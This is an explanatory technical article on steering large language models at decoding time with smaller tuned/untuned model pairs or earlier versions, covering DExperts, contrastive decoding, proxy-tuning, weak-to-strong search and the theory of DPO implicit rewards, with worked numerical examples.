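# Steering large language models with smaller models or earlier model versions

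## What it means to steer a large model with a smaller or earlier one

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. Its developers usually shape its behaviour through further training, which changes its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions). Other methods leave the weights unchanged. As the large model generates text, a smaller model, or a comparison between two versions of one model, provides a signal about which continuations people would prefer. The program that runs the models uses this signal to shift or select the output. The large model is called the *target model*, and the one that provides the signal is called the *guide model*. Related research does retrain the large model, but on feedback from a weaker one.

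### Predicting and choosing the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results add up to one:

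$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. It can pick the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), often after excluding the least likely tokens.

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by $e$, about 2.7, so anyone with access to the logits can steer what a model writes without changing its weights. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so anyone with that access can also compare the probabilities two models assign to the same passage, whichever model wrote it.

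### How tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant

Pretraining on web text produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base model Llama 3.1 405B was given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied the name, then continued with executive orders, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered in two sentences and stopped. The first step in turning a base model into a tuned one is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue the same next-token training, but on prompts paired with good responses.

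Preference tuning comes next, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model so that its responses scored higher. Reward models usually relate scores to rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the responses' rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

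A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model pushed hard enough against it will find responses that score well and read badly. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from the *reference model*, the version from which tuning started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses $y$ that the tuned model $\pi$ writes, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and a larger $\beta$ penalizes disagreement more heavily. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that this *KL penalty* keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

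Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other, so that the log-ratio $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is higher for the preferred response. This log-ratio serves as a reward, so it is called an *implicit reward*. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO keeps the KL penalty, because the reference model stays in the formula.

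In 2026 preference tuning is one of several training stages. Lambert describes recipes that add large amounts of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then merge several specialist models into one. The difference between a current tuned model and its base therefore includes a good deal of trained reasoning, in addition to the instruction-following and preferences that made up most of the difference in older steering experiments.

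### What a small tuned model has to offer

The InstructGPT results make it plausible that a smaller model could steer a larger one. Human raters preferred the outputs of the tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. Although the small model surely held less knowledge, it had learned what people wanted from an answer and the large one had not.

A small tuned model's predictions reflect both its preferences and its gaps in knowledge, so copying them would make the target model worse. Steering methods try to separate the two by comparing the tuned model with its untuned version, which has most of the same gaps. Subtracting the untuned model's log-probabilities from the tuned model's cancels much of what they share and leaves the change that tuning made. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models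 using Small Language Models*, call this difference the "behavior delta". In their example with Meta's Llama 2 models, they add the difference between the 7B chat model and the 7B base model to the 70B base model.

Their example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model correctly answers with a place but gets the city wrong. The small base model spreads its probability over places and a year of birth, because it does not identify which kind of answer the question calls for. Dividing the tuned model's probabilities by the base model's gives a ratio that favours places over years. The large base model has the facts but also fails to identify the kind of answer needed. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the correct city the most probable answer.

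How well this can work depends on what tuning does. If pretraining supplies the knowledge and tuning mostly selects a manner of answering, a small model can learn that manner and pass it to a larger one. Mitchell and colleagues set out to test roughly this idea. Lambert rejects its strong form, the "superficial alignment hypothesis", because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and raise its scores on many reasoning tests. In his view, light tuning only draws out what a base model already contains, but the heavy training that frontier models now get does more. If he is right, a small model should pass on tone, format and caution more easily than skill.

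### From detoxifying GPT-2 to proxy-tuning

The arithmetic is older than its use for general preferences, and the broader idea of steering one language model with a second, usually smaller one is older still. GeDi, a method from 2020, used a second model to estimate how likely each possible next token was to make the text toxic. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2 from producing toxic text. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic internet comments (the "expert") and another on toxic ones (the "anti-expert"), then added the difference between their logits to those of the untouched target:

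$$\tilde{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ is the *guidance strength*, which they set to 2. They sampled 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the share of prompts for which an automatic classifier rated at least one continuation toxic. They also measured fluency using perplexity, which is lower when a larger language model assigns the text a higher probability.

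| What wrote the text | Chance of a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| The non-toxic expert on its own | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 Large, steered with the anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| GPT-2 Large, steered by a GPT-2 Large pair | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| GPT-2 Large, steered by a GPT-2 Small pair | 0.118 | 38.20 |

The expert on its own barely helped, although it came from the same tuning as the expert in the large pair. Nearly all of the effect came from the contrast. The small pair reduced toxicity as much as the large pair did, with some loss of fluency. Human raters saw a more modest gain. When they compared single continuations, they judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. Some of the difference between the human and automatic results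 comes from the raters' milder test, since a single continuation is less likely to be toxic than the worst of 25. Liu and colleagues also warn that automatic toxicity classifiers are far from accurate.

Contrastive decoding, introduced a year later, used the small model in the opposite role. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that the faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small ones. So they scored each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, and looked for text with a high score. The difference alone is unreliable because it measures a ratio, and any ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous without meaning anything. In one of their examples, the nonsense token "NetMessage" got the best score because the large model gave it a probability of about 3 in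 a billion and the small model gave it one tens of thousands of times lower. They therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. With that limit, human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from ordinary nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens. The method's signal doesn't include human preferences and captures only what scale adds.

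Emulated fine-tuning (Mitchell and colleagues) replaced the expert and anti-expert with a *tuned and untuned pair*, the same model after and before preference tuning. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) started from *DExperts* and developed nearly the same procedure, which they called proxy-tuning. They also noticed that large base plus small tuned minus small base can be regrouped as the small tuned model plus the difference between the large and small base models. That difference is the signal used in contrastive decoding, here applied to an assistant.

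### Three sources of the signal

The most common source is a small model in tuned and untuned versions. Developers publish many models in both versions, so such a pair is often freely available. The meaning of "untuned" varies. For Mitchell and colleagues, it means the pretrained base model, so the difference between the two versions includes everything learned since pretraining. In DPO, the reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, so the difference isolates the effect of preference training.

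An earlier version of the target model can also serve as the guide. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the log-ratio between a tuned model's probabilities and those of the model it came from behaves as a reward, regardless of tuning method or model size. A program can therefore compare a large tuned model with its predecessor and strengthen or partly reverse the tuning's effect on the output. The guide then contains no less knowledge than the target, which removes one source of error. But the signal contains only preferences the target has already learned, and computing it requires running two large models.

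Other researchers train a small model specifically to be a guide. *LLMdoctor* (2026) uses a 7B "doctor" to steer "patient" models of up to 70 billion parameters. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a guide of only 4 million parameters to accept or reject tokens proposed by models of 3 to 8 billion. They found that the guide's decisions are close to random for most tokens. Their method therefore ignores the guide unless it is confident and the token carries some meaning, which skips about half of the interventions. A trained guide can target exactly the behaviour its developers want, but it requires data collection and training, and it has no untuned version that could be used to subtract out its weaknesses.

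### Why not simply retrain the large model?

Nearly every paper cites the cost of tuning a large model as the reason to steer it with smaller ones. Mitchell and colleagues considered a group that can tune Falcon-7B but can't afford to tune Falcon-180B. Tuning has since become more expensive. According to Lambert, a single experimental run in the 2026 research on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Steering shifts some of the computation from training to text generation. Each new token takes one pass through the large model and two through the small ones, which adds little computation when the small models are much smaller than the large one.

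Outsiders cannot retrain a model whose owner keeps the weights private, but they can steer it using its outputs. One approach, *token-level reweighting*, multiplies the target's next-token probabilities by the guides' ratio, as in the Yo-Yo Ma example. It needs only the target's output probabilities, though an interface may reveal few of them. In 2021, *DExperts* steered a GPT-3 model using the top 100 log-probabilities at each step; proxy-tuning had only the top five for GPT-3.5. Another approach, *chunk-level search*, needs no probabilities from the target. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) samples several short continuations from the target and keeps the ones scored highest by a pair of small models, one tuned and one untuned.

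Preferences also differ between people and change over time. Zhou and colleagues observe that nobody can train a new large model for each person's values, but swapping a small guide is easy. Mitchell and colleagues mix two behaviour deltas in adjustable proportions to trade helpfulness against harmlessness while the model runs.

### When the model is stronger than its supervisor

The last motive is to prepare for models whose work people can't judge. RLHF works when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask what happens when people no longer can, for instance when a model writes a million lines of complicated code. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, argue that the quality of human preference labels already declines as models improve. If people are going to supervise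 models more capable than they are, it would help to know how much of a strong model's ability a weak supervisor can draw out.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied this by using a small model in place of the human. They tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model performed better than its weak supervisor, which they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They then measured how much of the gap it had closed between the weak supervisor and the same strong model trained on correct labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when they added a training term that rewarded it for backing its own confident answers. On predicting which chatbot response people prefer, the task closest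 to preference tuning, it closed only about 10%. No single method helped on every task. The results may also overstate how well this would work for superhuman abilities, because the strong models had already been trained on plenty of human-level work, and no comparable data will exist for abilities beyond the human level.

Shared vocabulary obscures the differences between this kind of training and steering. Zhou and colleagues also describe their search as an instance of weak-to-strong generalization, although it doesn't train the large model. A steered model needs its guide for every answer and reverts to the original when the guide is switched off. The weak model used in training is no longer needed afterward, but whatever the strong model learned from it, including errors, stays in the weights.

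## The theory that turns two versions of a model into a reward

Steering with a tuned and an untuned model uses the difference between their log-probabilities to score text. The mathematical justification is that preference tuning seeks the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution, and we can derive the reward from it.

### The best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty

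Take a single prompt $x$, with a fixed reward $r(x,y)$ for every possible response $y$, and suppose that tuning can produce any distribution over responses. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Since $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

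The denominator resembles a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total fixes this. The total is the *normaliser*, $Z(x)$, and the result is a proper distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this substitution the objective takes the form that *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives:

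$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula this way in the DPO paper. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint (here, that the probabilities add up to one).

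The ideal tuned model takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by the exponential of the response's reward divided by $\beta$, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference toward high-reward responses. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses that the reference could have produced. A large $\beta$ keeps the tuned model close to the reference. A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, however high its reward.

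### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the central identity:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is $\beta$ times the implicit reward. The second can't be computed in practice, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $10^{450}$ responses of 100 tokens. But the second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO relies on this cancellation, since the Bradley–Terry model uses only that difference.

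For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference probability × exponential of reward | 1.359 | 0.500 |
| Tuned probability (divided by the total, 1.859) | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Log-ratio of tuned to reference | 0.380 | −0.620 |

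The log-ratios differ by exactly 1, which is the gap between the rewards. Adding $\log Z = 0.620$ to each restores the original 1 and 0. The tuned model still gives the worse response 27% of the time because favoring the better one any further would increase the KL penalty by more than the reward. Always giving response A would earn a reward of 1 but incur a KL penalty of 0.693, for a total of 0.307. That is below both the 0.5 from not tuning at all and the optimum of 0.620.

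The log-ratio recovers the reward only up to scale. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the tuned probabilities become 0.881 and 0.119, and the log-ratios differ by 2. Someone who has only the two models can't tell whether that difference came from rewards 1 apart with $\beta$ at 0.5 or rewards 2 apart with $\beta$ at 1.

The implicit reward also misses any constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. If both responses had a reward of 10, tuning would change nothing and both log-ratios would be zero, just as if both rewards were zero. The implicit reward can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but it can't be used to compare responses to different prompts. Rafailov and colleagues proved that nothing else is lost. If the reference model gives every response some probability, then among all the rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one equals $\beta$ times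 a log-ratio.

A log-ratio of zero also doesn't separate good responses from bad ones. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) show that the average log-ratio over text from the reference model is always negative unless the two models agree exactly. In the example it is −0.12. They use this to explain why, in DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls even as their lead over the rejected ones grows. Developers commonly tune the reference model on those same preferred responses, so the average log-ratio over such text has to drop.

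### From whole responses to single tokens

Like a response's log-probability, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. The formula follows from arithmetic, and a program can use it to compute a running score after every token. The reward applies only to a finished response, so it is less clear what a score for half a response means. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues answered this question by treating each token as a separate decision.

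Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the text before token $t$. Its value, $V^*(s_t)$, is the reward that the optimal model can expect from there on average, minus $\beta$ times the KL cost still to come. For a finished response the value is simply the reward. Choosing the next token is then the original problem in miniature, with the value of the extended text in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right)$$

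Taking logarithms shows that $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio is the change in value which that token brings about. When the program adds these changes up, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

$$\beta\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = V^*(s_{H+1}) - V^*(x)$$

At the end of the response, the right-hand side equals $r(x,y) - V^*(x)$. Comparing this with the central identity shows that $V^*(x)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the two accounts are consistent.

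The earlier example shows this if the response starts with one more token, which leads either to the choice between A and B or to a dead end where the reward is always 0. The reference gives each opening a probability of 0.5. The first opening has a value of 0.620 (the $\log Z$ from before), the dead end has a value of 0, and the prompt has a value of 0.357. The first opening therefore has a log-ratio of 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263 before any reward is given. Continuing with A adds 0.380, for a total of 0.643. Continuing with B subtracts 0.620, for a total of −0.357, the same as the dead end, which also finishes with no reward.

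Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, describe the partial score without mentioning an optimal model. They imagine the reference model finishing the response in every possible way, and take an average of the whole-response scores $r_\theta(y) = \beta\log\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ that gives extra weight to high ones:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\le t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}\mid x)} = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\Big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\Big|\, y_{\le t}\Big]$$

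The partial score always lies between the ordinary average of those scores and their maximum. For the promising opening, the average is 0.143, the maximum is 0.643 and the partial score is 0.263. The equation holds for any two models that generate one token at a time, however they were trained.

### Why the running score should help a search

Beam search, a common way to find high-scoring text, keeps several unfinished responses, extends each one and discards those with the lowest running scores. In most problems this is short-sighted, because the score so far is a poor predictor of the points still to come. But if a running log-ratio equals the change in value, it includes a forecast of how the response will end. In the two-token example, a search would keep the promising opening over the dead end at the first step. Zhou and colleagues rely on this argument to score unfinished text with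 a tuned model and its untuned version, so they don't need to train a separate model to predict values.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested a closely related claim. In theory, the optimal tuned model gives the highest probability to the response with the highest sum of reward and $\beta$-weighted reference log-probability, so a beam search for probable text should find better answers. They tested this on a DPO-tuned model with 2.8 billion parameters that summarised Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Using five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over ordinary decoding. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which the researchers took as a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

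The gain did not carry over well when Zhou and colleagues ran the same kind of search on four Llama chat models, using a benchmark of general instructions. Win rates rose for two models and fell for the other two, by at most one percentage point in each case. The difference in results may come partly from the task and partly from the chat models' training, which was more varied than a single round of DPO.

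For the intermediate values to cancel, each choice must also fully determine what comes next. This holds when a model writes text, since the next state is the old text plus one token, but not when an agent runs a program or searches the web, because the outcome is partly chance. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) finds that, in this case, an average over possible outcomes replaces the next value. The values then no longer cancel exactly in any one run, so the running total can drift from the agent's actual prospects.

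### How much a single token's score means

There is some evidence that the scores of individual tokens pick out the right places. In one example from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, a Reddit user had been offered a job at a salary of 38,000, and the researchers altered a correct summary to describe a management position at 250,000. The log-ratios for the false salary and job level stood out, while those for the other tokens stayed about the same, even though DPO had trained the model only on comparisons of whole summaries. In a larger test, Yuan and colleagues trained log-ratio models on labels for whole solutions to mathematics problems, then used the scores for individual steps to choose among candidate solutions. This worked better than a strong baseline that used automatically generated labels for each step, and it needed less than 1/38 of the training data.

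Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that training constrains only a response's total score. Many ways of dividing a score among tokens give the same total, so the model's division may reflect formatting or other accidents. If the totals were right for every possible response, they would fix each token's share, because probabilities must add up to one, but training covers only a few responses to each prompt.

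Their experiments support the objection, mostly for the smallest models. They compared standard implicit rewards with a version trained to predict success from every unfinished solution. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the standard versions scored 25.4 and 27.8 at locating the first error in a solution, and the new version scored 39.1. The gap was much smaller at choosing among complete solutions, where the standard versions scored 25.1 and 26.3 and the new version scored 28.1. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the error-location scores were 42.2 and 42.4 for the standard versions and 45.6 for the new one. The test solutions also had a different format from the training solutions, so the gap reflects sensitivity to format as well as poor division of the reward among tokens.

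### Any tuned model is optimal for some reward

The derivation began with a reward and ended with a model. Mitchell and colleagues run it in the other direction. Take any tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and the model it came from, and define the reward as $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Inserting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) = \pi_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)$$

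The probabilities on the right already sum to 1, so the normaliser is 1. The tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for the reward the pair defines.

This greatly widens the supply of guides, because a guide need not have been trained with a reward. Mitchell and colleagues use Vicuna, which its developers tuned by supervised learning alone, on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. The log-ratio between Vicuna and its base model still works as a reward in the formulas. Some researchers use a single model instead of a pair. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a reward can be extracted from the logits of a model trained to predict the next token, on the assumption that its training text shows nearly ideal behaviour.

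### What the identity cannot establish

Every tuned model is optimal for the reward implied by its own tuning, so this optimality is not evidence that any particular model is good. A model damaged by adding random noise to its weights would be optimal for the reward defined by the damage. The anti-expert in *DExperts*, tuned on toxic comments, is optimal for a reward that favours toxicity. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that the reward behind an arbitrary language model may not be smooth or well behaved. Whether the log-ratio tracks what people want depends on the tuning data and on what the model learned from it. Studies such as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) find that implicit rewards often generalise worse than separate reward models.

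The log-ratio also depends on the choice of untuned model. If that model is the pretrained base, part of the log-ratio comes from supervised fine-tuning, which is unrelated to a reward model trained on human rankings.

Even when a reward drove the training, the log-ratio matches that reward only if training reached the optimum. RLHF approximates $\pi^*$ by sampling responses and adjusting the weights step by step until developers stop. The resulting model is optimal for its own log-ratio, which may differ from the reward used in training.

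More data would not necessarily close the gap, because the derivation assumed that tuning can produce any distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which it can't. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single adjustable number, and increasing it raises the first response's probability while lowering the second's. Nearly all the training comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first is better, so DPO raises its probability, which also lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. The implicit rewards are proportional to 1, −1 and 0, which ranks the best response last, and the model's average true reward falls below where it started. This happens even with unlimited, error-free preference data. A real model has billions of adjustable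 numbers and is far less rigid, but it still can't set the probability of every response independently.

In steering, the guides must score text that the target model wrote, and both may give it a tiny probability. This can cause the "NetMessage" problem from contrastive decoding. The ratio can still be informative, even for answers that a guide couldn't produce. Razin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its log-ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, although the model never generated a correct route itself. But that model was trained on exactly this kind of answer, while a small chat model may never have trained on anything like a much larger model's writing.

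The forecast in the running score has a similar weakness. In Yuan and colleagues' equation, it averages over the ways the small untuned model would finish the text. If a large model starts a proof that the small one could almost never complete, the opening can score low even when the large model would have finished the proof correctly. Zhou and colleagues concede that the text their search produces may not achieve the value the score predicts. Any proved bound on the quality of steered text therefore needs a further assumption about how well the guide's reward fits the target's writing.

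## How the signal is applied while the large model writes

A program that steers a large model can intervene before the large model picks each token, or it can choose among continuations of a few words or sentences after the large model has written them. It can also have the small model write some of the text. The method determines how much access to the large model the program needs, how much it can change the text and how much computation it adds.

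### Reweighting every token

Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning use the same formula. Let $s$ be the prompt plus the text so far, and let $v$ be a candidate for the next token. The target model gives $v$ the probability $\pi_L$, the small tuned model gives it $\pi^{+}$ and the small untuned model gives it $\pi^{-}$. The program draws the next token from

$$\tilde{\pi}(v\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\;\pi_L(v\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi^{+}(v\mid s)}{\pi^{-}(v\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

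Here $\alpha$ is the guidance strength, which both papers leave at 1 in their main experiments. For each new token the program does the following:

1. It runs all three models on the text so far.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, it subtracts the small untuned model's logit from the small tuned model's, multiplies the difference by $\alpha$ and adds the result to the target's logit.
3. It applies the softmax function and picks a token.
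4. It appends that token to the text that all three models will read at the next step.

Liu and colleagues add logits, while Mitchell and colleagues multiply probabilities. The two methods give the same result because a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by a constant shared by every token, and the softmax removes that constant.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
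|---|---|---|---|
| Small untuned model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned model | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Ratio of tuned to untuned | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Large model × ratio | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| Result at strength 1 (divided by the total, 0.725) | 0.414 | 0.276 | 0.310 |
| Large model × ratio squared | 0.150 | 0.400 | 0.169 |
| Result at strength 2 (divided by the total, 0.719) | 0.209 | 0.557 | 0.235 |

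At strength 1, token B's probability almost triples but is still the lowest. Greedy decoding would still pick A, but random sampling would pick B more than a quarter of the time. At strength 2, B becomes the most likely token. Token C's probability also rises slightly at strength 1, even though tuning made the small model less likely to use C, because tuning reduced A's probability by more.

The normaliser $Z(s)$ is easy to compute here because it sums over the vocabulary rather than over every possible response. This shortcut also makes the method approximate.

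The papers use $\beta$ in conflicting ways. Zhou and colleagues write the guidance strength as $1/\beta$, so their setting of $\beta = 1/4$ means a strength of 4. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues use $\beta$ to multiply the difference between the large and small untuned models in the regrouped formula, which starts from the small tuned model. Values of 1.2 and 1.5 make the output depend more on what the large model learned in pretraining. In the three-token example, setting this $\beta$ to 2 gives probabilities of 0.471, 0.087 and 0.442, so token B, which was the most likely at guidance strength 2, becomes the least likely.

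The three models do not always receive the same prompt. In the proxy-tuning experiments, the small chat model received each question inside the markers used in its training, and the two untuned models received it without them. On TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions, the chat model was also instructed to be honest and avoid false information. The ratio therefore included the effects of both that instruction and tuning.

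Tokens to which the small models assign very low probability can still get extremely high ratios, as "NetMessage" did in contrastive decoding. Mitchell and colleagues tried a safeguard based on the regrouped formula. They applied the ratio of the large untuned model to the small untuned model only within the smallest set of tokens that together held a chosen share, such as 95%, of the small tuned model's probability. Tokens outside that set kept the small tuned model's own weight. The safeguard made little difference to helpfulness. It slightly reduced factual errors at 95% but increased them at stricter settings, so the unfiltered formula may be less fragile than it looks, at least for Llama 2.

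### Sampling chunks and keeping the best

Chunk-level search selects among continuations sampled from the target model, without changing the model's probabilities. Zhou and colleagues control the search with three numbers. The beam width $W$ is how many unfinished responses the program keeps, $K$ is how many continuations it samples for each, and $L$ is the length of a continuation in tokens.

```
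start with W copies of the empty response
repeat until every kept response is finished:
    for each unfinished response:
        sample K continuations of L tokens from the target
    score every candidate:
        its log-probability under the small tuned model
        minus its log-probability under the small untuned model
    keep the W candidates with the highest scores
return the kept response with the highest score
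```

A finished response stays among the candidates with its score unchanged. The score covers the whole response so far, so a response with a strong opening can remain a candidate despite a weak later chunk.

The procedure becomes best-of-$N$ sampling when $W = 1$, $K = N$ and the chunk length is unlimited, because the target then writes $N$ complete responses and the program returns the best. It becomes ordinary beam search when each chunk is one token and every token in the vocabulary is a candidate. Zhou and colleagues use settings between these extremes. They used $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and $L = 5$ for short tasks. For instruction following, they used $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and $L = 30$ with targets of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and $W = 2$, $K = 2$ and $L = 30$ with targets of 70 billion.

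A response of 100 tokens with chunks of 5 takes 20 rounds. In each round the target writes 16 chunks, or 80 tokens, so it writes 1,600 tokens in total. Best-of-16 also makes the target write 1,600 tokens, but the small models choose only once, among 16 finished responses. In the search, they choose in every round, so they drop bad openings before the target continues them.

Guidance strength does not affect this procedure, because multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. The developer instead adjusts the amount of steering through $W$, $K$ and $L$. More candidates or shorter chunks give the small models more influence, but also raise the risk of selecting text that exploits errors in their scores. The best split between $W$ and $K$ depended on the task.

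The search can choose only among continuations that the target actually samples. Zhou and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the output close to the target's own distribution without an explicit KL penalty, but it is also a limitation. Liu and colleagues steered untuned Llama 2 models with a small model trained on mathematics solutions that always put the final answer after four hash marks. More than 99.7% of the steered answers followed that format, though the large models had not been tuned to use it. Reweighting can make a very unlikely token the most likely one in a single step, whereas a search could have produced the format only if the target happened to sample the hash marks.

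### Letting the small model write the opening

Steering seems to matter most near the start of a response. In instruction-following tests by Liu and colleagues, proxy-tuning changed the most probable next token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the dataset. It did so most often among the earliest tokens.

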